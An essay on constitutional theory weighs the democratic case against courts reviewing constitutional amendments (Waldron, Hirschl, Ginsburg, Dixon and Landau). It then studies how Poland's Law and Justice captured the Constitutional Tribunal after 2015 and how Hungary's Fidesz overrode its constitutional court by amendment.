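Even judges who serve no president face the objection that they have no right to overrule elected representatives on what the constitution should contain. Philosophers developed this argument against the review of statutes, and it needs a further step to reach amendments:

1. Citizens who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights are.
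2. They need a way to settle these disagreements, and majority decision treats them as equals.
3. A court that annuls a statute puts the judges' view in place of the majority's, but the losers can still try to amend the constitution.
4. A court that annuls an amendment leaves the losers no lawful answer.
5. Judges should therefore not review the content of amendments.

### The case for majority decision

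In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who disagrees with a new law about rights. The citizen asks why these few hundred legislators should decide, and why the ones who shared the citizen's view did not count for more. Waldron thinks a democracy can answer both questions. The citizen had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions count equally.

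A decision is harder to justify democratically when a court makes it. Elected politicians may have chosen the judges, but voters cannot hold the judges to account. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, often five to four, although they represent nobody and so have no claim of their own to an equal say.

Richard Bellamy reaches a similar conclusion in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) from a republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives without answering to them. He sees the democratic process itself as the main protection against this, because parties that need allies and expect to lose office one day have reason to listen to groups they might otherwise ignore. Seven and Vinx (2016), in *The Hegemonic Preservation Thesis Revisited*, observe that on this kind of view a court that can overrule the people is illegitimate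 even if its rulings are just. Waldron, however, accepts that clear evidence of judges' superior judgement about rights would weigh heavily in favour of review, but he finds none.

Defenders of judicial review often compare judges to the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast, because judges hold a people to a commitment it made when it was thinking clearly. Waldron replies that a bill of rights seldom commits anyone to a particular view of what a right requires, and that the comparison fits a moment of madness better than a considered change of mind. His first objection is weak against a precise unamendable clause, such as a two-term limit for presidents, because the clause specifies the commitment and judges need little judgement of their own to enforce it. His second objection still applies, because voters who want to drop the limit after debating it for ten years have changed their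 minds deliberately.

### Amendments and supermajorities

Waldron wrote about judicial review of statutes, where a constitutional amendment can override the court, and he did not think that possibility made review acceptable. Amendments usually need a supermajority, so a ruling by five judges can stand even when most legislators and most voters reject it.

That point also complicates the objection to reviewing amendments. If treating citizens as equals requires majority decision, a two-thirds rule already treats them unequally, since 34 legislators out of 100 can defeat the other 66. Someone who follows Waldron consistently has to object to most written constitutions, not only to the courts that protect them. People who accept the two-thirds rule need a different objection. The best one is that an amendment has already passed a demanding test, as India's unopposed reform of judicial appointments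 had.

The fourth premise, that the losers have no lawful response, is too strong. They can wait for vacancies on the court, persuade the judges to reverse themselves, or make a new constitution. But these options are slow or drastic, which gives a frustrated government a motive to pack the court or replace the constitution entirely. Landau and Dixon (2015), in *Constraining Constitutional Change*, found that the tools for restraining amendments can also restrain the replacement of a whole constitution, but only under demanding political conditions, and that they had mixed success in Venezuela, Bolivia and South Africa.

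Richard Fallon's *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) argues that legislators and judges should each have a veto over laws that might violate fundamental rights, because violating a right is usually worse than protecting it too generously. The argument doesn't depend on judges understanding rights better than legislators. It is a good reason to let courts strike down an amendment that permits torture, but a poor reason to let them strike down one that extends the vote or breaks up a monopoly, because a second veto always favours the existing constitution, which can be unjust.

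### Amendments that change the contest itself

Waldron's case assumes that elections and legislatures work reasonably well, that courts do too, that people are generally committed to rights, and that they disagree in good faith about what those rights are. These assumptions do not all hold when a government uses an amendment to cancel elections or ban its rivals.

The American scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should repair the political process when those in power have blocked it. Ronald Dworkin went further, arguing that a ruling that protects the conditions of democracy takes nothing away from democracy if the judges get it right. On this view, a majority's decision deserves respect only because citizens took part as equals, so a decision to end their equality cannot claim that respect.

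Waldron answers that citizens also disagree about the process, and have the same claim to an equal say in it. Women excluded from a vote on their country's electoral system could object to the exclusion, even though the vote was about how to vote. The answer is convincing for choices between democratic systems, such as proportional representation and single-member districts. It fails when an amendment prevents later majorities from reversing it, because defending the current majority's power to pass the amendment then means denying later majorities the same power.

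Waldron also distinguishes the people who win a vote from those whose interests it concerns, and notes that the two groups rarely coincide in American disputes over abortion or affirmative action. The real danger of majority tyranny arises when winners vote for their own advantage at the losers' expense. The two groups almost always coincide in amendments about political power, since the legislators who vote to lengthen terms or redraw districts are usually the ones who benefit. But judges have the same conflict of interest when they annul changes to their own appointment or discipline, as in India in 2015 and Colombia in 2016.

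A dysfunctional legislature does not automatically justify giving judges the final say. Waldron insists on comparing the two institutions, because if parliament is corrupt or prejudiced, a court with the same faults will not rescue anyone.

### Whether courts protect a fading elite

A more cynical objection concerns the motives of those who give courts their power. The political scientist Ran Hirschl calls it the hegemonic preservation thesis, and developed it at length in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004). In an article drawn from that book, Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, describes how it works:

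1. A group that has long dominated politics sees its support shrink as people with little previous influence gain seats.
2. While it still has the votes, it writes rights into the constitution and lets judges enforce them.
3. Business leaders support the change, because constitutional rights tend to restrict state interference with property and trade. Senior judges support it because they gain influence.
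4. After the group loses its majority, judges with a similar outlook go on protecting its policies.

The strategy is likely only where the public trusts judges to be impartial, the group largely controls appointments, and the judges' rulings predictably match its views.

Hirschl's four main cases are Canada in 1982, New Zealand in 1990, Israel in 1992 and South Africa in 1993. *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000) had already examined them. In Israel, members of the two largest parties, normally rivals, joined the left-wing Meretz party and other representatives of the secular middle class to pass two Basic Laws on rights. In Canada, the federal establishment faced Quebec nationalism. South Africa's white government had shown little interest in a bill of rights until majority rule was coming.

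New Zealand fits less well because, as Waldron points out, its Bill of Rights Act requires courts to apply statutes even when they violate rights. An elite that wanted judges to protect its policies therefore gained very little. South Africa's Constitutional Court did not simply protect the old elite, since in 2002 it ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

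The motive is less sinister in Tom Ginsburg's insurance theory. Politicians who do not know whether they will win the next election accept a strong court because it will protect them if they lose. Hirschl reports Ginsburg's comparison of three Asian democracies. South Korea, where three parties of similar strength were deadlocked, got a fairly strong constitutional court in 1988. One party dominated Taiwan's transition, and the court there remained relatively weak. In Mongolia, the former communists were strong but could not dictate terms, and the court's strength was in between. The contrast was similar in southern Europe. Spain and Portugal adopted strong constitutional review in the 1970s, but Greece, where one party held over 70 per cent of assembly seats, did not.

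In both theories politicians act out of self-interest, and a single case can fit either. Four kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | If insurance is the motive | If hegemonic preservation is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| When courts gain power | No party can count on winning | A long-dominant group is in lasting decline |
| Who supports the change | Parties on all sides | The established elite, without the rising groups |
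| Who chooses the judges | Rival parties together | The elite, or judges close to it |
| Whom later rulings help | Whoever is in opposition | The old elite, in office or out |

Later research generally supports the insurance theory better than Hirschl's. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg compared many countries and found that close electoral competition made adoption more likely. This does not refute Hirschl, since a declining elite also faces close elections, and the comparison shows little about whom the judges later favoured. But the left has sometimes had reasons to want review too. Austria's Social Democrats benefited from it between the wars, because the court mainly settled disputes between levels of government and they controlled the state of Vienna.

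Turkey looks like the best example of hegemonic preservation through limits on amendment. In 2008 the Constitutional Court annulled amendments that would have let women wear headscarves at universities, although 411 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for them and the constitution allowed the court to review only their form. Many scholars saw a secular elite using judges to hold off a religious majority. Seven and Vinx disagree, and set three conditions for a true case:

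- The rulings must be unjust in substance, not merely unpopular with the majority.
- A parliamentary democracy that respected rights must have been available as an alternative.
- The judges must have real independence, since a court under direct control would simply pass to the next government.

They doubt that Turkey ever met all three, and blame the weakness of its constitution rather than excessive judicial power. The court's later self-restraint partly supports them, because it has not made Turkey more democratic.

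Even where Hirschl is right about motives, the conclusion is limited, because a party's opponents may still need a court ten years after the party created it for selfish reasons.

### Judges who took the power themselves

Theories about why politicians empower courts don't explain why most courts that review amendments have that power, because politicians never gave it to them. *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Nicola Tommasini, 2024) gives an initial estimate that about two thirds of these courts established the power for themselves, and that many of the others expanded the power the constitutional text gave them.

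Tommasini asks why politicians tolerate judges who claim the power to strike down amendments. Attacking a court takes time and may split the governing coalition or lose votes. It also leaves the government without the court's protection if it loses the next election, so Ginsburg's insurance theory of why politicians create courts also helps explain why they keep them. Judges who want the power can therefore wait until retaliation would be politically damaging, or make it less worthwhile. Tommasini finds three ways of doing so in Colombia, India and Malaysia.

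The first objection concerns timing. Colombia's Supreme Court, which reviewed amendments under the constitution of 1886, let the dictator Gustavo Rojas Pinilla amend it as he liked in the 1950s. On 5 May 1978, when President Alfonso López was about to leave office and the race to succeed him was close, the court annulled an amendment that called a limited constituent assembly. The next president, Julio Turbay, passed similar reforms through Congress. The court waited almost two years to annul those as well, until elections were months away. Both plans would have created a separate constitutional court and subjected the judges to a disciplinary regime, so from the start the judges used their power to annul amendments to protect their own position.

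Judges can also claim the power to strike down amendments while letting the government win, as India's did in Golaknath by applying their new rule only to future amendments. Or they can use a case of little political interest. Malaysia's top court rejected the basic structure doctrine in 1977. In 1988, after a dispute inside the ruling party drew in the courts, the government removed the head of the judiciary, and parliament deleted the words giving the courts "judicial power". The Federal Court accepted the doctrine in principle in 2010 and relied on it more clearly in 2017, in a land compensation dispute. The following year it declared that parliament could not remove judicial review even by amendment.

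Tommasini links Malaysia's change to the election of 2018, which ended six decades of rule by one coalition. The dates fit only loosely, because the court had issued all three rulings before the vote that May, although the coalition had been weakening since it lost its two-thirds majority in 2008. Timing also doesn't easily explain the Indian case, because Indira Gandhi was near the height of her power when the judges decided Kesavananda. Tommasini can attribute that ruling to a different strategy, since the government won most of the case, but with three strategies to choose from, almost any successful ruling will look strategic afterwards.

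The account still makes the democratic objection more serious, because judges gave themselves a power that nobody had voted for, often when elected politicians could not easily respond. Tommasini does not conclude that they were wrong, and notes that many scholars admire the Colombian ruling of 2010 against a third presidential term. The account also implies that judges establish the power most easily where parties already compete on fairly equal terms. A court has much weaker protection against a dominant party that wants to amend the constitution to stay in power permanently.

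### Delay instead of a final veto

In *Transnational Constitutionalism and a Limited Doctrine of Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (2015), Rosalind Dixon and David Landau argue that judges should annul an amendment only if it seriously threatens democracy, and should check their view against the practice of other democracies. If many healthy democracies do without a feature, it is probably not essential. A commission that appoints judges would normally pass this test, but cancelling elections would fail it everywhere.

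They also expect an annulment only to delay a determined government, which can often pack the court or replace the constitution. The delay is valuable if it gives opponents time to organise or lasts until an election. In Colombia it was enough, because Uribe's second term was about to end. This view largely answers the complaint that judges have the last word, but it concedes that they may fail to stop the governments they most need to stop.

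The doctrine is harder to apply to a written clause, because drafters have often protected things that democracy does not require. Silvia Suteu argues in *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021) that such clauses may entrench a bargain between elites or an exclusive idea of the nation. Romania's clause, for example, protects the official language. An amendment making Hungarian a second official language would probably violate it, and a judge could uphold the amendment only by ignoring part of the text. Suteu's doubts apply more to long lists of unamendable matters than to a clause limited to elections and basic political rights.

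Several alternatives avoid giving judges a final veto. Under British law, a court can declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, but the statute remains in force. A similar declaration about an amendment would warn the public but leave the decision to politicians, so it would be of little use if they intend the damage. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and a few parts much harder. Drafters can then protect elections without making the rest as hard to change, though a party with enough seats can still meet the higher threshold.

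A second vote after an election is more promising, because it lets the electorate judge the amendment before it takes effect. Drafters could require this vote for every amendment, or only for those that a court has found dangerous, in which case the judges would suspend the amendment until the next parliament confirmed it. A confirming vote in the same parliament would achieve nothing, since the two thirds who passed the amendment could pass it again. For the president with eighteen months left in office, a suspension alone might prevent a third term, because the second could end before the next parliament was able to confirm the amendment.

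### A majority that entrenches itself

Suppose a party wins 45 per cent of the vote and, thanks to the electoral system, 134 of the 200 seats in parliament. It uses its two-thirds majority to write the boundaries of its safest districts into the constitution and to raise the threshold for future amendments to four fifths. At the next election its opponents win 60 per cent of the vote and 150 seats, but they need 160 to undo the changes.

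This amendment violates Waldron's principle, because a party that most voters rejected has restricted what a later majority can do. It does not follow that judges should annul it, but the usual remedy of winning the next election is no longer available. Wrongly upholding a dangerous amendment is also harder to correct than wrongly annulling a harmless one, because supporters of the harmless amendment can campaign and try again, while opponents of the dangerous one may not get another fair chance.

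A suspension until after the next election would help a good deal, because the party would have to win again under the old boundaries. If it won, the amendment would still bind later majorities who had never agreed to it. When an amendment stops voters from reversing it, the case for a permanent limit is stronger than the democratic objection, as long as the judges are independent. The party in this example may already have enough votes to end that independence.

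### Reformers and the judges they inherit

Suppose a party has governed for twelve years and chosen eleven of the fifteen constitutional judges, some of them irregularly. It then loses an election heavily, and the new government, which has two thirds of the seats, proposes an amendment that ends all fifteen judges' terms early. The judges annul the amendment for violating judicial independence.

The democratic objection is most persuasive here, because a defeated party still governs through its appointees, much as Hirschl describes. Yet an aspiring autocrat could propose an identically worded amendment. Dixon and Landau (2022) observe in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that governments use the same mechanisms, including constitutional amendment, to erode and restore democracy, a difficulty familiar to the reformers in Hungary and Poland in 2026.

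The rule for filling the vacant seats is probably the best evidence of the new government's intent. If the government can choose all fifteen judges alone, it is replacing one captured court with another. The amendment looks much more like an attempt to repair the court if each appointment needs the opposition's consent. Judges could apply this test in principle, but the judges on this court would be deciding whether to keep their own jobs.

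If the reformers had to wait for another election, the old judges might spend four years annulling their laws. Norway's amendment procedure suggests a way to shorten the wait. Members propose an amendment in one parliament, and the next parliament votes on it after an election. An opposition party can therefore publish its reform in advance, campaign on it and pass it soon after winning, while a government that thinks of a useful amendment only after taking office has to wait until after the next election.

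## How Poland's governing majority captured a court without amending the constitution

In October 2015 the right-wing party Law and Justice won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. It would have needed up to 307 votes there to amend the constitution. Within fourteen months the party had taken over the leadership of the Constitutional Tribunal without an amendment.

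### Capture, packing and ordinary change

A political group captures a court by bringing it under lasting control, so that the court no longer rules against the group on issues that matter to the group. Methods include packing the court, threats and budget cuts. Capture is hard to observe because judges who side with the government may simply agree with it, so scholars pay close attention to how the judges got their seats.

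*Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) defines packing as an irregular, actively driven change in the composition of an existing court that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. A change is irregular if it breaks existing constitutional rules or conventions, so lawful turnover is not packing. For example, Franklin Roosevelt could not get Congress to enlarge the US Supreme Court in 1937, but deaths and retirements let him choose seven of its nine justices by the end of 1941.

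Court reform can also add judges, which makes it harder to distinguish from capture. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew slowly from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, under several presidents and justice ministers and with its chief justice's consent. In Argentina, by contrast, President Carlos Menem raised the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, which gave him four seats to fill at once and produced what Argentines called the "automatic majority".

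If a government appoints judges irregularly and then stops losing the cases it most needs to win, that is better evidence of capture than unpopular rulings, since independent judges also make decisions that most voters dislike. Packing a court does not guarantee that the government will win those cases, because the new judges may turn out to be independent.

Kosař and Šipulová sort packing into three strategies:

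- Expanding adds seats, as Menem did.
- Emptying reduces the number of working judges, for example by abolishing seats, blocking appointments or keeping judges off cases.
- Swapping replaces judges without changing the size of the court, for example through a lower retirement age or abusive impeachment.

Poland's constitution fixes the tribunal at fifteen judges, so Law and Justice could not expand it by ordinary law. The party combined the other two strategies, keeping three elected judges off the tribunal and putting three others in their seats.

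### Ten judges for five seats

The Sejm elects the tribunal's judges for single nine-year terms. In June 2015, when the liberal-centrist Civic Platform still led the government, the Sejm passed a law that let it fill every seat due to fall vacant that year. Civic Platform's candidate had just lost the presidency to Andrzej Duda, whom Law and Justice backed. On 8 October, at its last session before the election, the Sejm elected five judges. Three of the seats fell vacant on 6 November, before that Sejm's term ended, but the other two fell vacant in December, after the new Sejm had met.

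Duda did not swear in any of the five. On 25 November the new Sejm declared, without citing a legal basis, that their elections had no legal effect. The tribunal told the Sejm not to elect anyone until the tribunal had ruled on the June law. The Sejm still elected five replacements on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them at 1.30 the next morning, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016).

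Later that day the tribunal ruled that a seat belongs to the Sejm in whose term it falls vacant. Neither party had been entitled to all five:

| Seats | October's choice | December's choice | Who was entitled to the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, vacant from 6 November | Never sworn in | Sworn in | October's three judges |
| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December | Never sworn in | Sworn in | December's two judges |

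The tribunal also held that the president must promptly swear in any judge the Sejm elects. Duda's office replied that he could not swear in the October judges because he had already sworn in five others. In January 2016 the tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, admitted the two valid December judges but gave the other three no cases, which left twelve working judges.

### Statutes, an unpublished ruling and a new president

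On 22 December 2015 the Sejm rewrote the tribunal's procedure. In cases brought by state bodies, at least thirteen judges had to sit, and they could annul a law only by a two-thirds vote. The tribunal had to take cases in order of arrival and normally wait six months before a hearing. The new rules took effect on publication. With twelve judges, the tribunal could reach the quorum only if Duda swore in a judge he had refused to swear in, or if Rzepliński admitted someone whose seat, under the tribunal's own ruling, belonged to another judge.

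On 9 March 2016 the twelve judges declined to apply the new procedure and annulled the whole statute. They reasoned that the same provisions could not be both the subject of the case and the rules for deciding it. *Poland's Constitutional Crisis* (2018) describes this as an escape from a Catch-22. India's Supreme Court had faced a similar problem in Minerva Mills, when it had to decide whether a ban on its own review was valid.

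The two new judges dissented from the decision to proceed this way, arguing that the statute was in force and therefore bound the tribunal. Their objection has some merit, because it is hard to hold judges to the law if they may disregard any procedural rule they doubt. But treating the tribunal as bound would be worse. As the Venice Commission pointed out, parliament could then pass an ordinary law abolishing constitutional review with immediate effect, and no court could examine it.

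Under the constitution the tribunal's rulings are final, and the government must publish them immediately. They take effect on publication. The prime minister, Beata Szydło, refused to publish the March ruling because the tribunal had not followed the statute it was annulling. The Sejm kept legislating:

| Statute | Main provisions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | A new election for all five seats; an early end to the terms of the tribunal's president and vice-president | The tribunal annulled the main parts in December |
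| 22 December 2015 | The thirteen-judge quorum and two-thirds vote | The tribunal annulled it; the government withheld the ruling |
| 22 July 2016 | A duty to give cases to every judge who had taken the oath | The tribunal annulled this duty in August; the government withheld the ruling |
| 30 November and 13 December 2016 | An acting president of the tribunal, with the same duty | The rules took effect |

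The government published the two withheld rulings in June 2018, with a note that the tribunal had issued them unlawfully and that the statutes they concerned were no longer in force.

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. The next day Duda made Julia Przyłębska, one of the two judges validly elected in December 2015, acting president, and she immediately admitted the three disputed judges. The judges met the same day to nominate a permanent president. Eight of the fourteen present refused to vote because a colleague was missing. The other six, including the three disputed judges, voted, and Duda appointed Przyłębska. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the appointment broke Polish law, which required candidates to have the support of a majority of the judges (*The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025).

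Judges chosen by Law and Justice were still a minority of the tribunal's fifteen, but its president assigns cases. In October 2017 a panel of five, including two of the disputed judges, voted four to one to uphold the rules that had let those judges join the tribunal.

### Why the amendment threshold did not help

Poland's constitution already contained much of what Germany added to its own in 2024 to protect its constitutional court, including the number of judges, the length of their terms, the ban on re-election and the binding force of rulings. Law and Justice left those provisions in place and exploited the steps needed to put them into practice. Officials had a duty to swear in judges, assign them cases and publish rulings, but when they refused, nobody could act in their place.

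The oath was an especially weak point because an ordinary statute, not the constitution, required it. Either side can exploit it. In 2026 Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, refused to swear in five judges elected by Law and Justice's opponents (Szczerbiak 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*).

The first three of the four conditions for a limit to bind held in December 2015. The constitution contained the rule, the tribunal had jurisdiction, and the judges applied the rule against both parties. The fourth condition, that officials obey, failed. Officials disobeyed for long enough for the tribunal's membership to change. The third condition then failed too, because the new bench did not apply the rule, and the government had less and less reason to disobey.

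Law and Justice, which had won its majority of seats with under 38 per cent of the vote, thus avoided the negotiation with opponents that a two-thirds requirement is meant to force. In *The current dismantling of the rule of law in Poland*, Ewa Łętowska, a former judge of the tribunal, recalls a puzzled foreigner asking about a parliamentary majority "elected by a minority" that was changing the system. In early 2016 deputies proposed an amendment to end the terms of all the tribunal's judges, but it never passed, and the party captured the tribunal without it.

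An unamendable clause protecting the tribunal would probably have made little difference, because the same twelve judges would have had to apply it and the same prime minister would have had to publish their ruling. The amendment threshold still had some value, because it forced the government to break the law openly. Foreign courts could later identify the breaches without judging whether the government's aims were good, although their findings came years after the takeover.

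### What the tribunal did under new control

Wojciech Sadurski's *How Democracy Dies (in Poland)* describes how the government first paralysed the tribunal and then turned it into an active supporter. *Judicial transformation* (Dalla Pellegrina, Kantorowicz and colleagues, 2025), a statistical study of the tribunal's constitutional review decisions from 2003 to 2023, fits the second stage. It found that judges sided with the government markedly more often after the 2015 election. The change came mainly from judges appointed by the new majority, while those already on the bench adapted little.

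This suggests that replacing judges worked better than pressuring them. It does not prove that the new judges took orders, since a party can get similar results by lawfully appointing people who share its views. The study's evidence is most useful when considered alongside the irregular appointment of three of the new judges.

The tribunal's best-known ruling came on 22 October 2020, when it held that abortion on the ground of severe fetal defects was unconstitutional. Nearly all legal abortions in Poland were on that ground. Most of the deputies who had asked for the ruling belonged to Law and Justice. The Sejm had rejected a near-total ban in 2016 after mass protests, but the ruling tightened the law without a vote in parliament. Huge protests followed, and the government used its control of the official gazette to delay publication for three months, even though its own side had won and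 the constitution required it to publish immediately.

The content of the abortion ruling is weak evidence of capture. In 1997, before the dispute, the tribunal had annulled a law that allowed abortion for social reasons, so independent judges might have reached the same result in 2020. Piotr Pszczółkowski, a former Law and Justice deputy whom the party had put on the tribunal in December 2015, was one of the two dissenters. Judges in the three disputed seats took part in the ruling, which raises the separate problem of whether the bench was lawful.

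Two rulings of 2021 served the government's interests more directly, by shielding its changes to the judiciary from review:

- On 14 July the tribunal rejected the binding force of interim orders from the EU's Court of Justice on the organisation of Polish courts. One such order had told Poland to suspend a new chamber's power to discipline judges.
- On 7 October, at the prime minister's request, it held parts of the EU treaties unconstitutional as the Court of Justice interpreted them. It denied that Polish courts could examine whether other judges had been properly appointed.

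Germany's constitutional court also claims the right to limit European integration, so the claim alone does not show that a government controls the judges. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the claim, holding that no national court may decide for itself how far EU powers extend. More relevant to capture, it also found that the Polish tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because three of its judges and its president had been irregularly appointed. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025).

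### Xero Flor and the damaged turf

The first European judgment on the disputed judges came from a case brought by Xero Flor, a company that grows turf. Deer and wild boar had damaged its fields, and a ministerial regulation limited its compensation. The company complained to the tribunal that only a statute could restrict property rights in this way. In July 2017 a five-judge panel, including Mariusz Muszyński, who held a disputed seat, discontinued the case by three votes to two.

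The company then went to Strasbourg, relying on the right to a "tribunal established by law" in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021), applied a test with three steps:

1. Was there a manifest breach of national law when the judge was appointed? The court found three. The Sejm had no legal basis for cancelling the October elections, it then elected judges to seats that were already filled, and Duda refused to swear in the judges entitled to them.
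2. Did the breach concern a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, or was it merely technical? The rule about which Sejm may fill a seat was fundamental, and the authorities had made matters worse by defying the tribunal's rulings.
3. Did national courts effectively review the problem and offer a remedy? Poland's government conceded that the company had no procedure for challenging the judge's election.

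Poland relied on the tribunal's own ruling of October 2017, which had upheld the rules admitting the disputed judges. The Strasbourg court gave that ruling little if any weight, because the tribunal had ignored its earlier rulings and two members of its panel were deciding on their own status. On 7 May 2021 the Strasbourg court's seven judges held unanimously that Muszyński's participation had violated Article 6.

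The reasoning is useful beyond Poland because it relies on the country's own constitution and its judges' rulings from before the takeover, so the court did not need a theory of how constitutional judges should be chosen. This also limits the reasoning, since a government that first changed the rules lawfully would commit no breach as obvious as Poland's. The reasoning may still cover such cases, because the court said that a procedure can appear to comply with national law and still defeat the purpose of the right.

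The company received 3,418 euros in costs but no compensation for its turf, because the Strasbourg court could not speculate about how a lawful panel would have ruled. The judgment also could not remove Muszyński. Przyłębska said that the Strasbourg court had no legal basis to rule on the matter, as Notes from Poland's *Poland's constitutional court not a tribunal established by law, rules ECHR* (2021) reported. That November, at the justice minister's request, the tribunal held that Article 6 was partly incompatible with Poland's constitution.

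### Law and Justice's case

Law and Justice said it was correcting an attempt by a defeated party to entrench itself. The complaint had a real basis, because Civic Platform had filled two seats that belonged to the next Sejm. The tribunal warned that the same method would have let a parliament fill seats years in advance, and the Venice Commission agreed that the conflict had begun with the previous majority.

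The government gave the Venice Commission several reasons why all five elections should fall:

- In 1997 an outgoing majority had left three seats for its successor, which created a constitutional custom.
- All five vacancies would have arisen under the new Sejm if the previous president had called the election slightly earlier.
- With the October judges in place, the old majority would have chosen fourteen of the fifteen members, which violated pluralism.
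- Judges of the tribunal, including its president, had helped to prepare the June law.

The first two are weak, because one event eighteen years earlier hardly amounts to a custom and nobody alleged that the president had delayed the election on purpose. The fourth raises a fair concern about impartiality, but the judges who had acted as experts withdrew from the case about that law.

The argument about pluralism is the most serious. Even without the two premature elections, the old majority would have chosen twelve of the fifteen judges. The Venice Commission replied that constitutional judges do not represent the parties that elect them, and that three of the sitting judges had also received opposition votes. The principle is right, but a new government facing this bench could reasonably doubt that it would get a fair hearing. Still, the imbalance came largely from Civic Platform's two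 terms in office, and ordinary vacancies would have corrected it over the following years.

Law and Justice also argued that the tribunal could review laws but not individual elections, so its ruling on the three judges exceeded its jurisdiction. The argument has some merit, because in January 2016 the tribunal itself declined to review the Sejm's resolutions electing judges. But the party was poorly placed to reject the ruling, because on 23 October 2015 its own deputies had asked the tribunal to annul the provision behind the October elections of judges. They withdrew the request on 10 November, after winning the parliamentary election, and Civic Platform submitted an identical one a week later.

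A broader defence appeals to democracy. The Center for Fundamental Rights' *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal* presents the dispute as a struggle between a nation that expresses its will in elections and a "juristocracy" of liberal European judges. Waldron's objections to judicial review give that view some support, but they are arguments for limiting what judges may do. Law and Justice instead kept the tribunal's power to annul laws and changed who exercised it. The tribunal's abortion ruling then settled a question that Waldron would leave to elected representatives.

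Law and Justice's claim that it was correcting earlier appointments justifies two new judges, both of whom the tribunal accepted, but not the three disputed appointments, the quorum rule or the failure to publish rulings. The Venice Commission recommended that Poland eventually amend its constitution to require a qualified majority for electing judges, with a mechanism for breaking deadlocks. Under such a rule, both Civic Platform in October 2015 and Law and Justice that December would have needed opposition votes.

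## How Hungary overrode its constitutional court by amendment

Hungary's governing party had the votes to amend the constitution, unlike Poland's, which broke the law because it lacked them. In April 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic partner won 52.7 per cent of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, five more than an amendment needed. Parliament had one chamber, and the constitution contained no unamendable provision and required no referendum on amendments.

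### Override compared with packing

A parliament overrides a court by amendment when it writes into the constitution a rule that the court has struck down. This changes the standard the sitting judges apply, whereas packing the court changes who the judges are. Each override deals with only one ruling and needs a majority large enough to amend the constitution, while a packed court can keep helping a government that has lost that majority.

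Hungary's parliament routinely amended the constitution to override its constitutional court, a step that is unremarkable when a large majority uses it only occasionally to correct the judges. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) counts twelve amendments between the 2010 election and the end of the old constitution in December 2011, and describes a consistent pattern of amending the constitution in response to rulings.

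### The 98 per cent tax

In the summer of 2010 parliament amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxes on public-sector income received contrary to "good morals". It then imposed a 98 per cent tax, backdated to the start of the year, on severance payments above two million forints (roughly €7,000). The government was targeting officials with lavish payoffs, but the threshold was low enough to include long-serving public employees. On 26 October the Constitutional Court annulled the tax, reasoning that payments guaranteed by law could not be presumed immoral.

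Parliament overrode the court in November by amending the constitution. It deleted the reference to good morals and allowed retroactive taxes reaching back five years. It also stripped the court of most of its jurisdiction over budget and tax laws. The judges could now annul such laws for their content only if they violated human dignity, the right to life, data protection, freedom of thought and religion, or rights connected with citizenship. This excluded challenges based on property and equality, the rights most useful against a tax.

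In May 2011 the judges used a ground of review they still had, human dignity, to annul the part of the new tax that applied to income from 2005 to 2009. The ruling was resourceful, but few tax laws are harsh enough to violate dignity.

### Fifteen judges and the ruling of July 2011

Electing a constitutional judge already took two thirds of parliament. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each party group also had to nominate the candidates, so even a government with two thirds needed help from the opposition. In July 2010 parliament made the committee's membership proportional to seats, which gave the coalition control of both steps. A year later it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Halmai (2018) gives the number of judges elected by the new majority at successive dates:

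| Date | Judges elected by the new majority |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | 7 of 15 |
| February 2013 | 8 of 15 |
| April 2013 | 9 of 15 |

The court had a chance to resist before most of them arrived, when it ruled in July 2011 on petitions against the amendments on retroactive taxation and its own fiscal jurisdiction. Since 1994 the judges had held that they could not review the constitution. They now accepted that they could check whether parliament had passed an amendment correctly, but still declined to judge its content. They warned that shrinking the court's powers beyond a certain point would overturn the separation of powers, but left the amendments in force.

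The judges were applying their long-held view of their jurisdiction, much as the Conseil constitutionnel had in France. Capture does not explain the result, because the coalition had chosen only two of the sitting judges at that point.

### A new constitution and the removal of judges

The coalition had meanwhile used its own votes alone to replace the whole constitution with the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012. Anyone could previously ask the court to review a law in the abstract, but now only the government, a quarter of the deputies or the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, Hungary's ombudsman, could do so. The opposition could collect the 97 deputies' signatures it needed only if the Socialists cooperated with the far-right party Jobbik, so most of the important challenges came from the ombudsman.

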